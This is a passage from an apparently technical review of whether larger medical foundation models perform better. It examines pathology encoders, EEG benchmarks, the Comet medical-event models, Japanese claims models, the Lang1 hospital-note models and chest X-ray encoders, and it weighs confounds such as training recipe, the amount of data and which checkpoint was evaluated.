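| H-Optimus-0 | 40% | 18% | 45% |
| Midnight | 64% | 36% | 48% |
| CONCH v1.5 | 57% | 37% | 47% |
| Virchow2 | 63% | 44% | 57% |

All five encoders scored below chance on TCGA, although they were right 63% to 69% of the time when the three patches came from one institution. Zhang and colleagues found that encoders trained on over 100 million patches did no better than those trained on far fewer, so they suspect the training objective instead. This remains a hypothesis because they did not train encoders with different objectives on the same data.

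The two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. *HERO* counts slides, while MOSAIC counts patches, and a developer can take many similar patches from one slide. MOSAIC also omits Phikon-v2, UNI and Prov-GigaPath, which produce much of the trend in *HERO*. With only five encoders, most of them fairly robust by PathoROB's standards, MOSAIC could easily miss a moderate trend. Virchow2, which has by far the largest archive in the *HERO* comparison, does have the highest average across the three MOSAIC datasets above.

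The measures also rank individual encoders differently. On Camelyon, H-Optimus-0 has a higher PathoROB index than UNI2-h (0.703 against 0.544), but it scored 21 points lower on MOSAIC. PathoROB uses only a patch's closest neighbours. MOSAIC samples patches from each class whether or not they are close, and two normal patches can show very different kinds of tissue. An encoder may therefore place a patch near a good match from another hospital without placing it near every patch of that class.

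MOSAIC also tested general language models that accept images, with instructions to ignore differences in staining. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 73% on Camelyon16, better than any encoder. The advantage was less consistent than the paper's title suggests, since Gemma 3 scored 56% on the same dataset, below four of the five pathology encoders. On TCGA, however, Gemma 3 scored 53%, while its image encoder alone scored 39%. Embeddings may therefore contain useful information that a simple distance between them does not capture.

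### Further training at a fixed size

Training can change an encoder's robustness without changing its size. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten existing encoders with the same method, which needs no diagnostic labels. The table gives the PathoROB index for nine of them before and after fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Approximate parameters | Average before | Average after | Camelyon before | Camelyon after |
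|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 1.1B | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.703 | 0.933 |
| Midnight-12k | 1.1B | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.478 | 0.907 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1B | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 680M | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 630M | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| Phikon-v2 | 300M | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| AquaViT | 86M | 0.793 | 0.875 | 0.673 | 0.865 |
| H0-mini | 86M | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.717 | 0.842 |
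| Phikon | 86M | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |

The tenth, GenBio-PathFM, started highest and rose from 0.886 to 0.918. The average for all ten went from 0.72 to 0.87. (The 23% improvement that Filiot and colleagues report is the mean of the ten percentage gains. The average index itself rose by 19%.)

Fine-tuning UNI2-h raised its average by 0.151. Moving from UNI to UNI2-h, which has more than twice the parameters and was trained on 3.5 times as many slides, raised the average by 0.159. Someone comparing an original encoder with a fine-tuned one of a different size could easily mistake the effect of fine-tuning for an effect of size.

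Filiot and colleagues clustered Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings before and after fine-tuning and compared the clusters with the labels, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. After fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with tumour or normal tissue rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals. Before fine-tuning, embeddings from three hospitals with the same model of scanner grouped together, so much of the apparent hospital effect may come from scanners.

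After fine-tuning, all five encoders with more than 600 million parameters scored above all four smaller ones, both on average and on each of the three datasets. This pattern was much less clear before fine-tuning, when the two best encoders with 86 million parameters beat three of the five larger ones. H0-mini began level with its teacher but was 0.049 behind after fine-tuning.

Differences in training recipe may therefore have hidden an advantage of size, which appeared once all the encoders had the same final stage of training. The number of training slides does not explain the pattern well, because Midnight-12k finished first in the table with only about 12,000. But nine encoders from several developers are weak evidence, and the fine-tuning method may suit large encoders better. There is still no clear trend above 600 million parameters, which fits the plateau that Yajnik and colleagues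 found.

Further training sometimes makes less difference. Li and colleagues trained HERO for another 20,000 steps with an added objective that preserves the relations between parts of an image. Its robustness index rose only from 0.881 to 0.892, and its score for predicting gene expression fell from 0.414 to 0.404.

Filiot and colleagues found little sign of such a trade-off. Their average score for gene expression rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and their average on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. These gains are much smaller than their headline 43% improvement in performance, which is based on the encoders' ranks rather than their scores. They acknowledge that the robustness index is only a proxy. An encoder that groups patches by tissue should make it easier to train a head that works at another hospital, and Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost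 less accuracy when a head could exploit hospital differences. No one has yet tested whether the fine-tuned encoders predict biomarkers or survival more reliably at a new hospital.

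## EEG models and benchmarks that disagree about size

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Clinicians use it to detect seizures and score sleep, and engineers use it in brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device by, for example, imagining a hand movement. EEG recordings from two hospitals may not contain the same number of signals, whereas an encoder can read pathology slides from two hospitals in the same way, though their colours may differ.

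An EEG foundation model is an encoder that developers pretrain on many hours of unlabelled recordings, usually by hiding parts of the signal and training it to fill them in. Researchers then use labelled examples to adapt it to a task. Results differ across three benchmarks published in 2026 on whether larger models work better.

### Electrodes, montages and patients

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark EEG-Arena. The number of electrodes varies across its datasets, from two channels in sleep recordings to 144 in migraine recordings.

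A montage is the set of electrodes and the choice of which voltages to subtract from which. A non-bipolar montage compares every electrode with a shared reference, while a bipolar montage compares electrodes in pairs. Suppose a brain wave raises one electrode by 40 microvolts and its neighbour by 35, relative to the reference. The non-bipolar montage shows two large waves, and the bipolar montage shows one 5-microvolt wave. A model trained on one montage may not recognise the same event in the other.

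Helwan, Henni and Abou-Abbas (2026) explain in *NOMAD-EEG* that the model LaBraM learns a separate code for each electrode name, so it cannot represent an electrode outside its list. REVE and their own model, NOMAD-EEG, instead use each electrode's position on the head, which lets them accept any arrangement. With only 5 of 19 electrodes, NOMAD-EEG's mean AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.891.

Patients also differ from one another. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* that even short recordings contain stable features specific to the individual, and that illness often appears as a departure from that person's baseline. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks shows how much these differences can matter. ShallowConvNet, a small network without pretraining, had to classify whether a listener was attending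 to the left or the right. It scored 67.7% on new recordings from people in its training data and 49.1% on people who were not, compared with 50% for guessing.

All three benchmarks include tests on new people, but they train and test each classifier on the same dataset, so the equipment, task and labelling are usually the same for the new people as for those in the training data. In the terms used for hospitals, these are in-domain tests of the classifier, and the data source is new only to the pretrained encoder. A high average across many datasets suggests that an encoder is widely useful, but it does not show that a seizure detector trained at one hospital would work at another. None of the results on size below measures a transfer loss.

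### Three benchmarks

The other two benchmarks come from *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Linear probing again keeps the encoder frozen.

| | EEG-Arena | OmniEEG-Bench | EEG-FM-Compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 30, from 20 families | 10, from 10 families | 12 families |
| Tests | 57 tasks from 23 datasets | 58 tasks from 54 datasets | 13 datasets |
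| Adaptation | Full fine-tuning and linear probing | Linear probing for the result on size | Full fine-tuning and linear probing |
| Score used to compare sizes | Average balanced accuracy or macro-F1 | Average rank | Mainly balanced accuracy |
| Result on size | No consistent gain | Larger models rank better | Larger models not necessarily better |

Balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers across the classes, so guessing between two classes scores 50% even if one is rare.

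EEG-Arena offers the most direct evidence against a simple benefit from size, because it includes several sizes from the same model families. REVE-base, with 69 million parameters, had a higher average than REVE-large, with 408 million, on both bipolar and non-bipolar recordings. On non-bipolar recordings, ST-EEGFormer-small (33 million) also beat the 111 million and 328 million versions. The pattern is not universal, since Chen and colleagues single out HEAR-large, but not the smaller HEAR-base, as one of four models notable for their ranks on non-bipolar recordings. However, HEAR-large has only 6 million parameters.

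Models of different sizes in the same family may still have been trained differently. Liu and colleagues' survey of EEG models lists a single corpus of 61,415 hours for all three sizes of REVE, so the amount of data was probably the same. It also lists a single figure for compute, so it is unclear whether the large model was trained for long enough. Chen and colleagues accordingly say that parameter count alone cannot explain their results.

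### One pair of models, adapted in two ways

The difference between linear probing and full fine-tuning could explain part of the disagreement. In EEG-FM-Compass, Liu and colleagues tested BrainOmni-Tiny (8.4 million parameters) and BrainOmni-Base (33 million) both ways, so we can check this within one model family. The table shows the larger model's gain or loss over the smaller one, in points of balanced accuracy, on new people from six of the datasets.

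| Dataset | Task | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014001 | Imagined movement | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| BNCI2014004 | Imagined movement | −0.83 | +1.43 |
| BNCI2015001 | Imagined movement | −1.24 | −1.16 |
| BNCI2014009 | P300 (response to a target) | +0.39 | +8.16 |
| BNCI2014008 | P300 | −2.09 | +7.60 |
| TUAB | Abnormal recordings | +7.57 | +2.29 |
| Average | | +0.53 | +3.03 |

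The larger model looks considerably better under linear probing. Most of the extra advantage comes from the P300 datasets, where the smaller model's frozen output was of little use. On BNCI2014008 the smaller model scored 51.3%, barely above guessing, but fine-tuning raised it to 61.4%, two points above the larger model. A small encoder whose frozen features are poor for a task may therefore still learn useful ones through fine-tuning.

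Which model wins also depends on the scoring method. With full fine-tuning, the smaller model won on four of the six datasets, so it would have the better average rank, but the larger model had the higher average score, entirely because of TUAB. Lu and colleagues compared models by rank, and Chen and colleagues by average score.

Each score is an average of three runs. The gaps on the first two datasets are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.8 to 0.9 points for each model. The 7.57-point gap on TUAB is far larger than that variation, but more than half of it comes from the smaller model getting worse after fine-tuning. Its score fell from 77.0% to 72.9%, while the larger model's rose from 79.3% to 80.5%.

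Dou and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their own model, INCEPT, which they pretrained on about 11,000 hours of recordings from the same hospital as TUAB. Its balanced accuracy on TUAB was 81.7% with linear probing and 81.0% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning adds little when the pretraining data already resemble the task.

Rankings in OmniEEG-Bench also changed with the method. BrainOmni came first with linear probing, followed by CBraMod and REVE. With full fine-tuning, CBraMod came first and LaBraM second. Both are far smaller than REVE, with about 4 million parameters in CBraMod and about 6 million in the released LaBraM. The correlation between size and rank that Lu and colleagues report comes from linear probing and might be much weaker with fine-tuning.

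This cannot be the whole explanation, however. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size with linear probing either.

### Which models, and how large

The choice of models probably matters at least as much. EEG-Arena does not include BrainOmni, which ranked first in OmniEEG-Bench. Liu and colleagues report that every model in EEG-FM-Compass has 33 million parameters or fewer, so their result provides little evidence about whether a model with several hundred million would do better.

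The benchmarks disagree on how large the models are. EEG-Arena lists BENDR at 157 million parameters and Neuro-GPT at 79.5 million, while EEG-FM-Compass lists them at 4 million and 0.16 million. One team probably counted the whole pretrained model and the other counted only part of it. Both models are also among the ten in OmniEEG-Bench, so the choice of count could move two of its ten models from one end of the size range to the other and substantially change the correlation between size and rank.

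Another weakness of Lu and colleagues' correlation is that each of its ten models comes from a different family. Newer models in the benchmark tend to rank better, and publication year was a stronger predictor than either size or the number of pretraining datasets. Size may therefore be confounded with release date, as it may be in *Medmarks*. Lu and colleagues attribute progress to several of these factors together.

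Their statistical test does not solve this problem. For each dataset, they calculated the correlation between a property of the models and the models' ranks, then tested whether these correlations tended to differ from zero. For the number of pretraining datasets, the median correlation was −0.27 (a lower rank is better), with P = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. With only ten models, the correlation in a single dataset would have to be about 0.65 in either direction to reach P < .05. As in the Colombian study, the P value overstates the evidence, because the test counts the same ten models again on every dataset.

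Overlap between pretraining and test data could also favour models with broad pretraining, because a developer who uses more public datasets is more likely to include one that a benchmark also uses. Chen and colleagues excluded results where the two overlapped. Liu and colleagues recalculated their rankings without the overlapping datasets, and the leading models kept their order. If any overlap remains in OmniEEG-Bench, it would strengthen the correlation with the number of pretraining datasets. It would also strengthen the correlation with model size if larger models are pretrained on more datasets.

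Many of EEG-Arena's tasks are closely related, with ten drawn from one sleep dataset and nine from one migraine dataset. A model that happens to suit those two datasets gains an advantage in the average score that it would be unlikely to gain if the 19 tasks came from separate datasets. OmniEEG-Bench has less of this problem because it has almost as many datasets as tasks.

On balance, the reversals within the REVE and ST-EEGFormer families are stronger evidence than a correlation across ten unrelated models. They show that a larger released EEG model can perform worse than a smaller one from the same family. Extra parameters could still help, because the larger versions may not have had the training they needed.

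Liu and colleagues suggest another reason why size might not help. EEG is noisy, and many models, including REVE, learn by reconstructing the raw signal. A model with enough capacity may use some of it to reproduce noise, which is no help in later tasks. If so, the remedy would be a different training objective rather than a smaller model. Testing this would require training models of several sizes with each objective.

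### More data with and without more parameters

Chen and colleagues also kept model size fixed and pretrained the REVE-base architecture on six amounts of data, from 600 to 30,000 hours, with the same objective and optimiser. After full fine-tuning, the average score rose by 6.69 points on familiar people and 4.22 on new people. The data doubled about 5.6 times over that range, so each doubling added an average of about 1.2 points on familiar people and 0.75 on new ones. Part of the gain could come from longer training if the larger corpora also meant more training steps. Even so, this experiment is much better evidence for the value of data than the comparisons above are for the value of size, because its models differ in so little else.

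Helwan and colleagues' results with NOMAD-EEG are hard to reconcile with such a steady benefit. They trained their main model, which has 12.0 million parameters, on 147 hours of EEG. They then trained a model with about 67 million parameters (5.6 times as many) on about 6,900 hours (47 times as much data), and it was not significantly better on any benchmark. At 0.75 points per doubling, the extra data alone should have added about 4 points.

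The benefit Chen and colleagues measured may be specific to REVE's architecture and training objective, since NOMAD-EEG learns by removing artificial noise from recordings instead of filling in hidden parts, as REVE does. Training of the larger model may also have stopped too early, because one pass through 6,900 hours takes 47 times as many steps as one pass through 147 hours.

The small NOMAD-EEG also outperformed REVE, which has 69 million parameters and was pretrained on about 60,000 hours of EEG, on imagined movement and on two seizure datasets. Helwan and colleagues ran both models under the same procedure, which makes the comparison fairer than one that copies scores from earlier papers. But they were testing their own model, and the two models differ in almost everything besides size.

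### Rankings that depend on the checkpoint

A model's score depends on when its developers stop training it, and models of different sizes may improve at different speeds. In this invented example, a small and a large model both start at 50% on some task. The small model approaches 70% quickly, and the large one approaches 75% slowly:

small: 70 − 20e^(−t)
large: 75 − 25e^(−t/3)

Here t is the number of training steps in units of 100,000.

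| Training steps | Small model | Large model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 62.6% | 57.1% | Small, by 5.5 points |
| 200,000 | 67.3% | 62.2% | Small, by 5.1 points |
| 400,000 | 69.6% | 68.4% | Small, by 1.2 points |
| 600,000 | 70.0% | 71.6% | Large, by 1.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 70.0% | 74.1% | Large, by 4.1 points |

Benchmarking both models at 200,000 steps would show that size hurts, while benchmarking them at 1,000,000 would show that it helps. The models' performance curves may also cross at different points on different datasets. At 500,000 steps, the large model might do better than the small one on sleep recordings but worse on seizures, and a few more days of training could change the number of wins even though neither model's size had changed. REVE-large's training could have stopped before or after such a crossing.

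Whether pretraining appears to help can also depend on which fine-tuning checkpoint is evaluated. Chen and colleagues compared ten pretrained models with untrained copies of the same architectures. The pretrained version was ahead for eight of the ten after one pass through the labelled data, and for all ten by the end of fine-tuning.

The benchmarks use different rules to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. Chen and colleagues kept the one with the best validation score, while Liu and colleagues used the last one. Using the last checkpoint disadvantages a model that peaks early, as may have happened to BrainOmni-Tiny on TUAB. If an earlier checkpoint had matched the 77.0% that the model reached with linear probing, the larger model's lead on TUAB would have been 3.5 points instead of 7.6, and its average lead over the six datasets would have disappeared.

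## Experiments that control the training recipe

REVE-large may have needed more training than it got, but its published training figures aren't enough to tell. Researchers who train every model themselves avoid this problem because they decide how much data each size receives and when training stops. Medical teams have done this with patient records, insurance claims, hospital notes and chest X-rays. Their experiments are better evidence about causes than comparisons of released models, although few test the models on a hospital that supplied no training data.

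### Comet and compute-optimal training

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) introduced Comet, a family of three models. Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, developed it with Microsoft Research and Yale. Comet takes a patient's record as input, not as text but as a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a lab result or the passage of a few months, and predicts the next event. To estimate a risk, it generates many random continuations of the record. If a stroke occurs in 3 of 60 continuations, the estimated risk is 5%.

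The records cover 118 million patients. The team trained the models from scratch on a random 90% of them:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet-S | 62M | 90B | 1,450 | 0.7 |
| Comet-M | 119M | 160B | 1,340 | 1.2 |
| Comet-L | 1B | 1.7T | 1,700 | 12.5 |

(The last two columns divide the training tokens by the number of parameters and by the 136 billion tokens in the training set.)

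Comet-L has 16 times as many parameters as Comet-S and trained on 19 times as many tokens. The team increased both together so that each model would be compute-optimal, meaning that no other model size would have reached a lower loss with the same amount of computation. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

Suppose a team can use C arithmetic operations for training. By the six-operations rule, C is about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, so doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a very small model lacks the capacity to use all its data and a very large one is trained on too few tokens.

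To find it, Waxler and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed budgets. For each budget they plotted loss against size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point. The best sizes and token counts followed two power laws:

N_opt = A · C^0.520
D_opt = B · C^0.512

With ten times the computation, the best model has about 3.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.3 times as many tokens. These growth rates are close to those for ordinary text (exponents of 0.49 and 0.51), but models of medical events need far more tokens per parameter. The estimated best ratio is about 1,000, compared with roughly 20 in the best-known study of text models.

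*DIVER-1* (2025), a study of brain recordings that include intracranial EEG (from electrodes inside the skull), shows the other side of the parabola. Very large models that received too few training updates did worse than smaller ones trained for longer. The result concerns how to allocate training compute, not how to move a model between hospitals, but it makes undertraining a more plausible explanation for REVE-large's poor performance.

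Compute-optimal training is a sensible way to build good models and a poor way to isolate the effect of size. Across the three Comet models, the correlation between log parameters and log tokens is above 0.99, even higher than in Gemma 3. To see the consequence, take a common formula for loss:

L = E + a / N^p + b / D^q

E is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Suppose that p and q are both 0.3 and that the loss of Comet-S is 0.20 above E. Moving to Comet-L then lowers the loss by 0.113 if that excess comes entirely from limited size, and by 0.117 if it comes entirely from limited data. These figures are too close for anyone to tell from the finished models which explanation is right.

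The exploratory runs are more informative. Within each budget, larger models were trained on fewer tokens, but across the four budgets size and tokens vary enough to estimate their separate effects on loss. These runs can't show how size alone affects clinical predictions, though, because Waxler and colleagues report clinical scores only for the three finished models and for earlier checkpoints of Comet-S and Comet-M.

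### From loss to clinical scores

A lower loss is only useful to a hospital if clinical predictions improve with it. The Comet team checked this on three groups of tasks: predicting what will happen during a visit, predicting complications of type 2 diabetes, and predicting readmission within 30 days. Plotted against loss, the scores followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can be written as

score = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

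The score is halfway between its floor and its ceiling when the loss equals L₀, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The team fitted each curve without Comet-L, the largest model, to see how well the smaller models' results would predict its score.

L₀ and k differ between tasks, so the same improvement in the model can raise the score a lot on one task and hardly at all on another, as it can with benchmarks of different difficulty.

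Partly trained and fully trained models of different sizes fell along the same curves. If that holds generally, size helps these predictions only by lowering the loss, and a smaller model trained longer to the same loss would do equally well. The evidence is limited because only two of the three sizes contributed more than one checkpoint, and a sigmoid with four adjustable numbers easily fits a modest set of points.

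Comet-L predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best task-specific model. Among patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol, it outperformed the smaller Comet models but scored below the task-specific models on every diagnosis.

On six first-time diagnoses, Comet-L beat the purpose-trained models on only one by AUROC but on all six by AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which gives more weight to how well a model picks out the rare positive cases. The number of simulated futures may explain the weak AUROC. Each disease affected fewer than 1.5% of patients over two years. If a patient's risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 simulated futures includes the disease. Comet then estimates the risk as zero and can't rank that patient above someone whose risk really is close to zero. Running more simulations raised scores on these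 tasks, with no change to the model's size or training.

All of these tests used the 10% of patients the team had set aside at random. Their records come from the same 310 health systems as the training data, so every test is in-domain. Setting aside whole health systems instead would have provided an external test.

### Five sizes on one set of insurance claims

Unlike the Comet team, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) gave every model size the same data in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*. Their records contain the diagnoses and medications of 2.3 million patients at 32 Japanese hospitals, and they used 1.6 million of those patients for pretraining. The models learned by filling in hidden codes and ages. All five had four layers and differed only in width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each event.

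| Parameters | Test loss | Fall in loss per doubling of size | Hours to reach lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2M | 8.22 | | 14.4 |
| 4.7M | 7.88 | 0.31 | 25.0 |
| 11M | 6.10 | 1.38 | 53.9 |
| 32M | 5.93 | 0.11 | 107.3 |
| 101M | 5.74 | 0.11 | 232.2 |

This is a much cleaner test of size than Comet, though a few other things changed with width. The two largest models overfitted at the default learning rates, so the team searched for lower rates for them but not for the smaller models. The number of intervals used to represent age also equals the model's width, so wider models received more precise ages.

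The loss fell with each increase in model size, but most of the improvement came between 4.7 and 11 million parameters. The loss sums the errors on diagnoses, medications and age, so a sudden improvement in just one of them could have produced that drop.

Aratake and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled patients to predict four events within the next year. For a first diagnosis of high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease, the 32M or 101M model had the best AUPRC. For a first prescription of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, or pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain, the 11M model did best. Its pretraining took 178 fewer hours than that of the 101M model.

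The team suggests that prescriptions are more regular because doctors follow guidelines, so a small model can learn the pattern, whereas disease onset depends on processes that the records only partly capture. This is reasonable, but four events are too few to establish it. The patients in the medication tasks also had longer records, with medians of 92 and 116 tokens compared with 49 and 81 for the diseases. More information about each patient could reduce the need for a large model, whatever the event. The team also fine-tuned all five sizes with the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

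In each task, the best of the five pretrained models also beat LightGBM, a standard decision-tree method that needs no pretraining. That comparison slightly favours the pretrained models if the team picked the best size using the same test results, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to overstate a model's true performance.

These results differ from Comet's, where clinical scores kept improving with the loss. Aratake and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the kind of model, since Comet simulates whole futures and theirs predict the answer to one yes-or-no question. Data may matter just as much, because each larger Comet model was trained on more tokens, while the Japanese models were all trained on the same 1.6 million patients. Extra parameters may help little on some tasks without extra data.

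Aratake and colleagues also split their patients at random and list the lack of external validation as a limitation. Their 32 hospitals came from a database that contains 487 others, so an external test would have been feasible.

### A 1B model for hospital notes

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of language models that NYU Langone, a New York health system, trained from scratch on its own notes and web text. The models come in three sizes, 100M, 1B and 7B parameters. The notes contain 80 billion tokens and the web text 627 billion, but each source supplied half of the tokens used in training.

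The team fine-tuned the models on five predictions: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. The test notes date from 2024, after all the pretraining notes. These are the mean AUROCs, as percentages:

| Model | Adaptation to the tasks | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | Full fine-tuning | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | LoRA | 80.5 |
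| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | None | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Full fine-tuning | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | None | 59.5 |

By these figures, a 1B model trained on local notes beats general models up to 671 times its size. But the general models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the two largest had no training on the tasks, while the 1B model was fine-tuned. The comparisons with Llama 3.2 1B and the 70B model are fairer, but both have problems.

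The score of 72.4 for Llama 3.2 1B seems to come from a single model that the team fine-tuned on all five tasks at once. An earlier version, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, gives separate scores, and their averages are quite different:

| Model | One fine-tuned model per task | One model for all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.6 | 72.2 |

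Lang1-1B leads by only 2.8 points when each task has its own model, but by nearly 13 points when a single model handles all five tasks, so clinical pretraining evidently helps much more in the five-task setting.

The 1B model's score of 82.6 is also higher than the 70B model's 80.5. The difference in fine-tuning is a more likely reason than a general 1B model being better suited to these tasks. The team fine-tuned every parameter of the 1B model but only had the resources for LoRA on the 70B model, and added LoRA's small matrices to just two parts of each layer. The HIV study had the same confound. The result is still useful to a hospital with similar equipment, which would face the same choice between fully tuning a small model and lightly tuning a large one. But it provides little evidence of how well a 70B model could perform with equal fine-tuning.

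Comparisons within the Lang1 family are better evidence about size. The 7B model performed only marginally better than the 1B model, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that size does not limit performance with this amount of data. Training the 1B model cost about $180,000 at cloud prices, so a hospital has good reason to check whether a larger model would help before paying for one.

The benefit of increasing model size from 100M to 1B depended on the training data. In the 2025 version, the team trained both sizes on an older collection of NYU notes, and the 1B model did better. They then trained both on a collection with more than 14 times as many words, which also covered more recent years and more types of note. On readmission, the 1B model improved and the 100M model did not. This fits the explanation suggested above for the Japanese models, that extra data helped only the model with enough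 capacity to use them. However, the two sizes were not trained identically, since the 100M model used a batch four times as large and read shorter stretches of text.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning pulled apart

Jiang and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the 1B and 7B models saved throughout pretraining, without fine-tuning, to see what each stage of training contributed. As pretraining went on, scores on two reading-comprehension tests rose, but AUROCs on the five hospital tasks stayed near or below 50%. Next-token prediction alone, even on a hospital's notes, did not teach the models to predict which patients would return.

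They then fine-tuned checkpoints of Lang1-1B on between 100 and 362,259 discharge notes labelled for readmission. For any fixed total of training tokens, using a larger share for fine-tuning gave a better score. The largest fine-tuning run used 742 million tokens, about 0.2% of the 314.5 billion used in pretraining.

With all the labelled notes, the pretrained model still beat an untrained network of the same design by 4.71 points of AUROC (7.03 in the 2025 version). Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled notes, Lang1-1B scored 17.9 points above a Llama 3.2 1B model that others had trained further on biomedical text. Both models have about a billion parameters, and the difference is larger than any plausible effect of size in this family.

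### Lang1 at a Boston hospital

Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1 externally. They took 1B models they had fine-tuned on NYU notes and ran them on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The AUROCs in the table come from the 2025 version, rounded to whole percentages.

| Task | Lang1-1B, NYU | Lang1-1B, Boston | Transfer loss | Llama 3.2 1B, NYU | Llama 3.2 1B, Boston | Transfer loss |
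|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 77 | 66 | 11 | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Death in hospital | 96 | 84 | 12 | 95 | 83 | 12 |
| Length of stay | 77 | 65 | 12 | 73 | 62 | 11 |

Lang1-1B scored higher than Llama in Boston on all three tasks, though its one-point lead in predicting deaths is well within the margin of error. The two models' transfer losses were almost the same. Pretraining on NYU notes therefore raised scores by similar amounts at both hospitals but did not reduce the loss in transfer.

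The losses of 11 or 12 points are probably due mostly to the patients rather than to a failure to transfer. When the team fine-tuned Lang1-1B on Boston notes instead, it scored 67.7 on readmission, 85.5 on deaths and 64.8 on length of stay, at most two points better than the version tuned in New York. These outcomes seem harder to predict in the Boston data for any model of this kind. Azizmalayeri and colleagues drew the same distinction between a flawed model and an unfamiliar population.

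The local models also had far fewer labels. The Boston readmission task had 42,180 training notes, about an eighth of the number from NYU, and the other two tasks had about 4,500 each. Llama 3.2 1B did better in Boston when tuned on the larger NYU set than when tuned on Boston's own notes. When the team cut the NYU readmission set to 42,180 notes, that advantage disappeared. If researchers compare a large model tuned on many labels with a small one tuned on few, they could easily attribute the difference to size.

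The Boston tests included only the 1B models, so they can't show whether the 7B model would lose less than the 1B or the 100M.

### Chest X-rays with size held fixed

The reverse experiment keeps the number of parameters constant and changes the training. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining two released image encoders on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. One encoder, MedImageInsight, learns to match each image with its written report. The other, RAD-DINO, learns from images alone, partly by filling in hidden patches.

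The team used five nested sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million images. Each encoder had the same training time on a given set, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. But that time grew from 20 minutes for the smallest set to almost 41 hours for the largest. MedImageInsight was trained on every set for 15 passes, or about 350 steps on the smallest and 41,000 on the largest. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. Training on 30,000 images for 41 hours would have separated the two effects.

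After each run, the team froze the encoder and trained a new head on its output. On X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, the average AUPRC for 20 findings followed a power law in the number of images x:

score = α · x^k

The exponent k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO, so doubling the images raised the score by about 0.8% and 0.3% of its value, respectively. Some findings improved much more, such as rib fractures, for which MedImageInsight's AUPRC rose from 45.1 to 51.8. On some tasks, 30,000 images were enough to beat the released encoders.

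Ilse and colleagues also used two public datasets. VinDr contains X-rays labelled with findings such as an enlarged heart. RANZCR-CLiP contains outlines of tubes and catheters. The team scored predicted outlines by Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the predicted and correct outlines.

| Encoder | Findings, Mayo Clinic (AUPRC) | Findings, VinDr (AUPRC) | Tubes, RANZCR-CLiP (distance, lower is better) |
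|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight, as released | 50.3 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| After 3.5M images with reports | 52.8 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| After 3.5M images with reports and tube labels | 52.7 | 60.7 | 36.5 |
| RAD-DINO, as released | 49.6 | 60.2 | 33.7 |
| After 3.5M images | 50.4 | 57.7 | 25.8 |

(The paper's averages for tubes repeat its figures for breathing tubes, so the last column averages its scores for the four types of tube.)

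The same further training, with no change in model size, made RAD-DINO slightly better on findings at the Mayo Clinic, worse on findings in VinDr and much better at outlining tubes in RANZCR-CLiP. Ilse and colleagues suggest that the released version happened to suit VinDr and that RAD-DINO lost some of what it had learned as it adapted to the Mayo Clinic's images. VinDr has only about 900 test images, so the 2.5-point fall is somewhat uncertain, but MedImageInsight's 6.9-point gain there is harder to attribute to chance.

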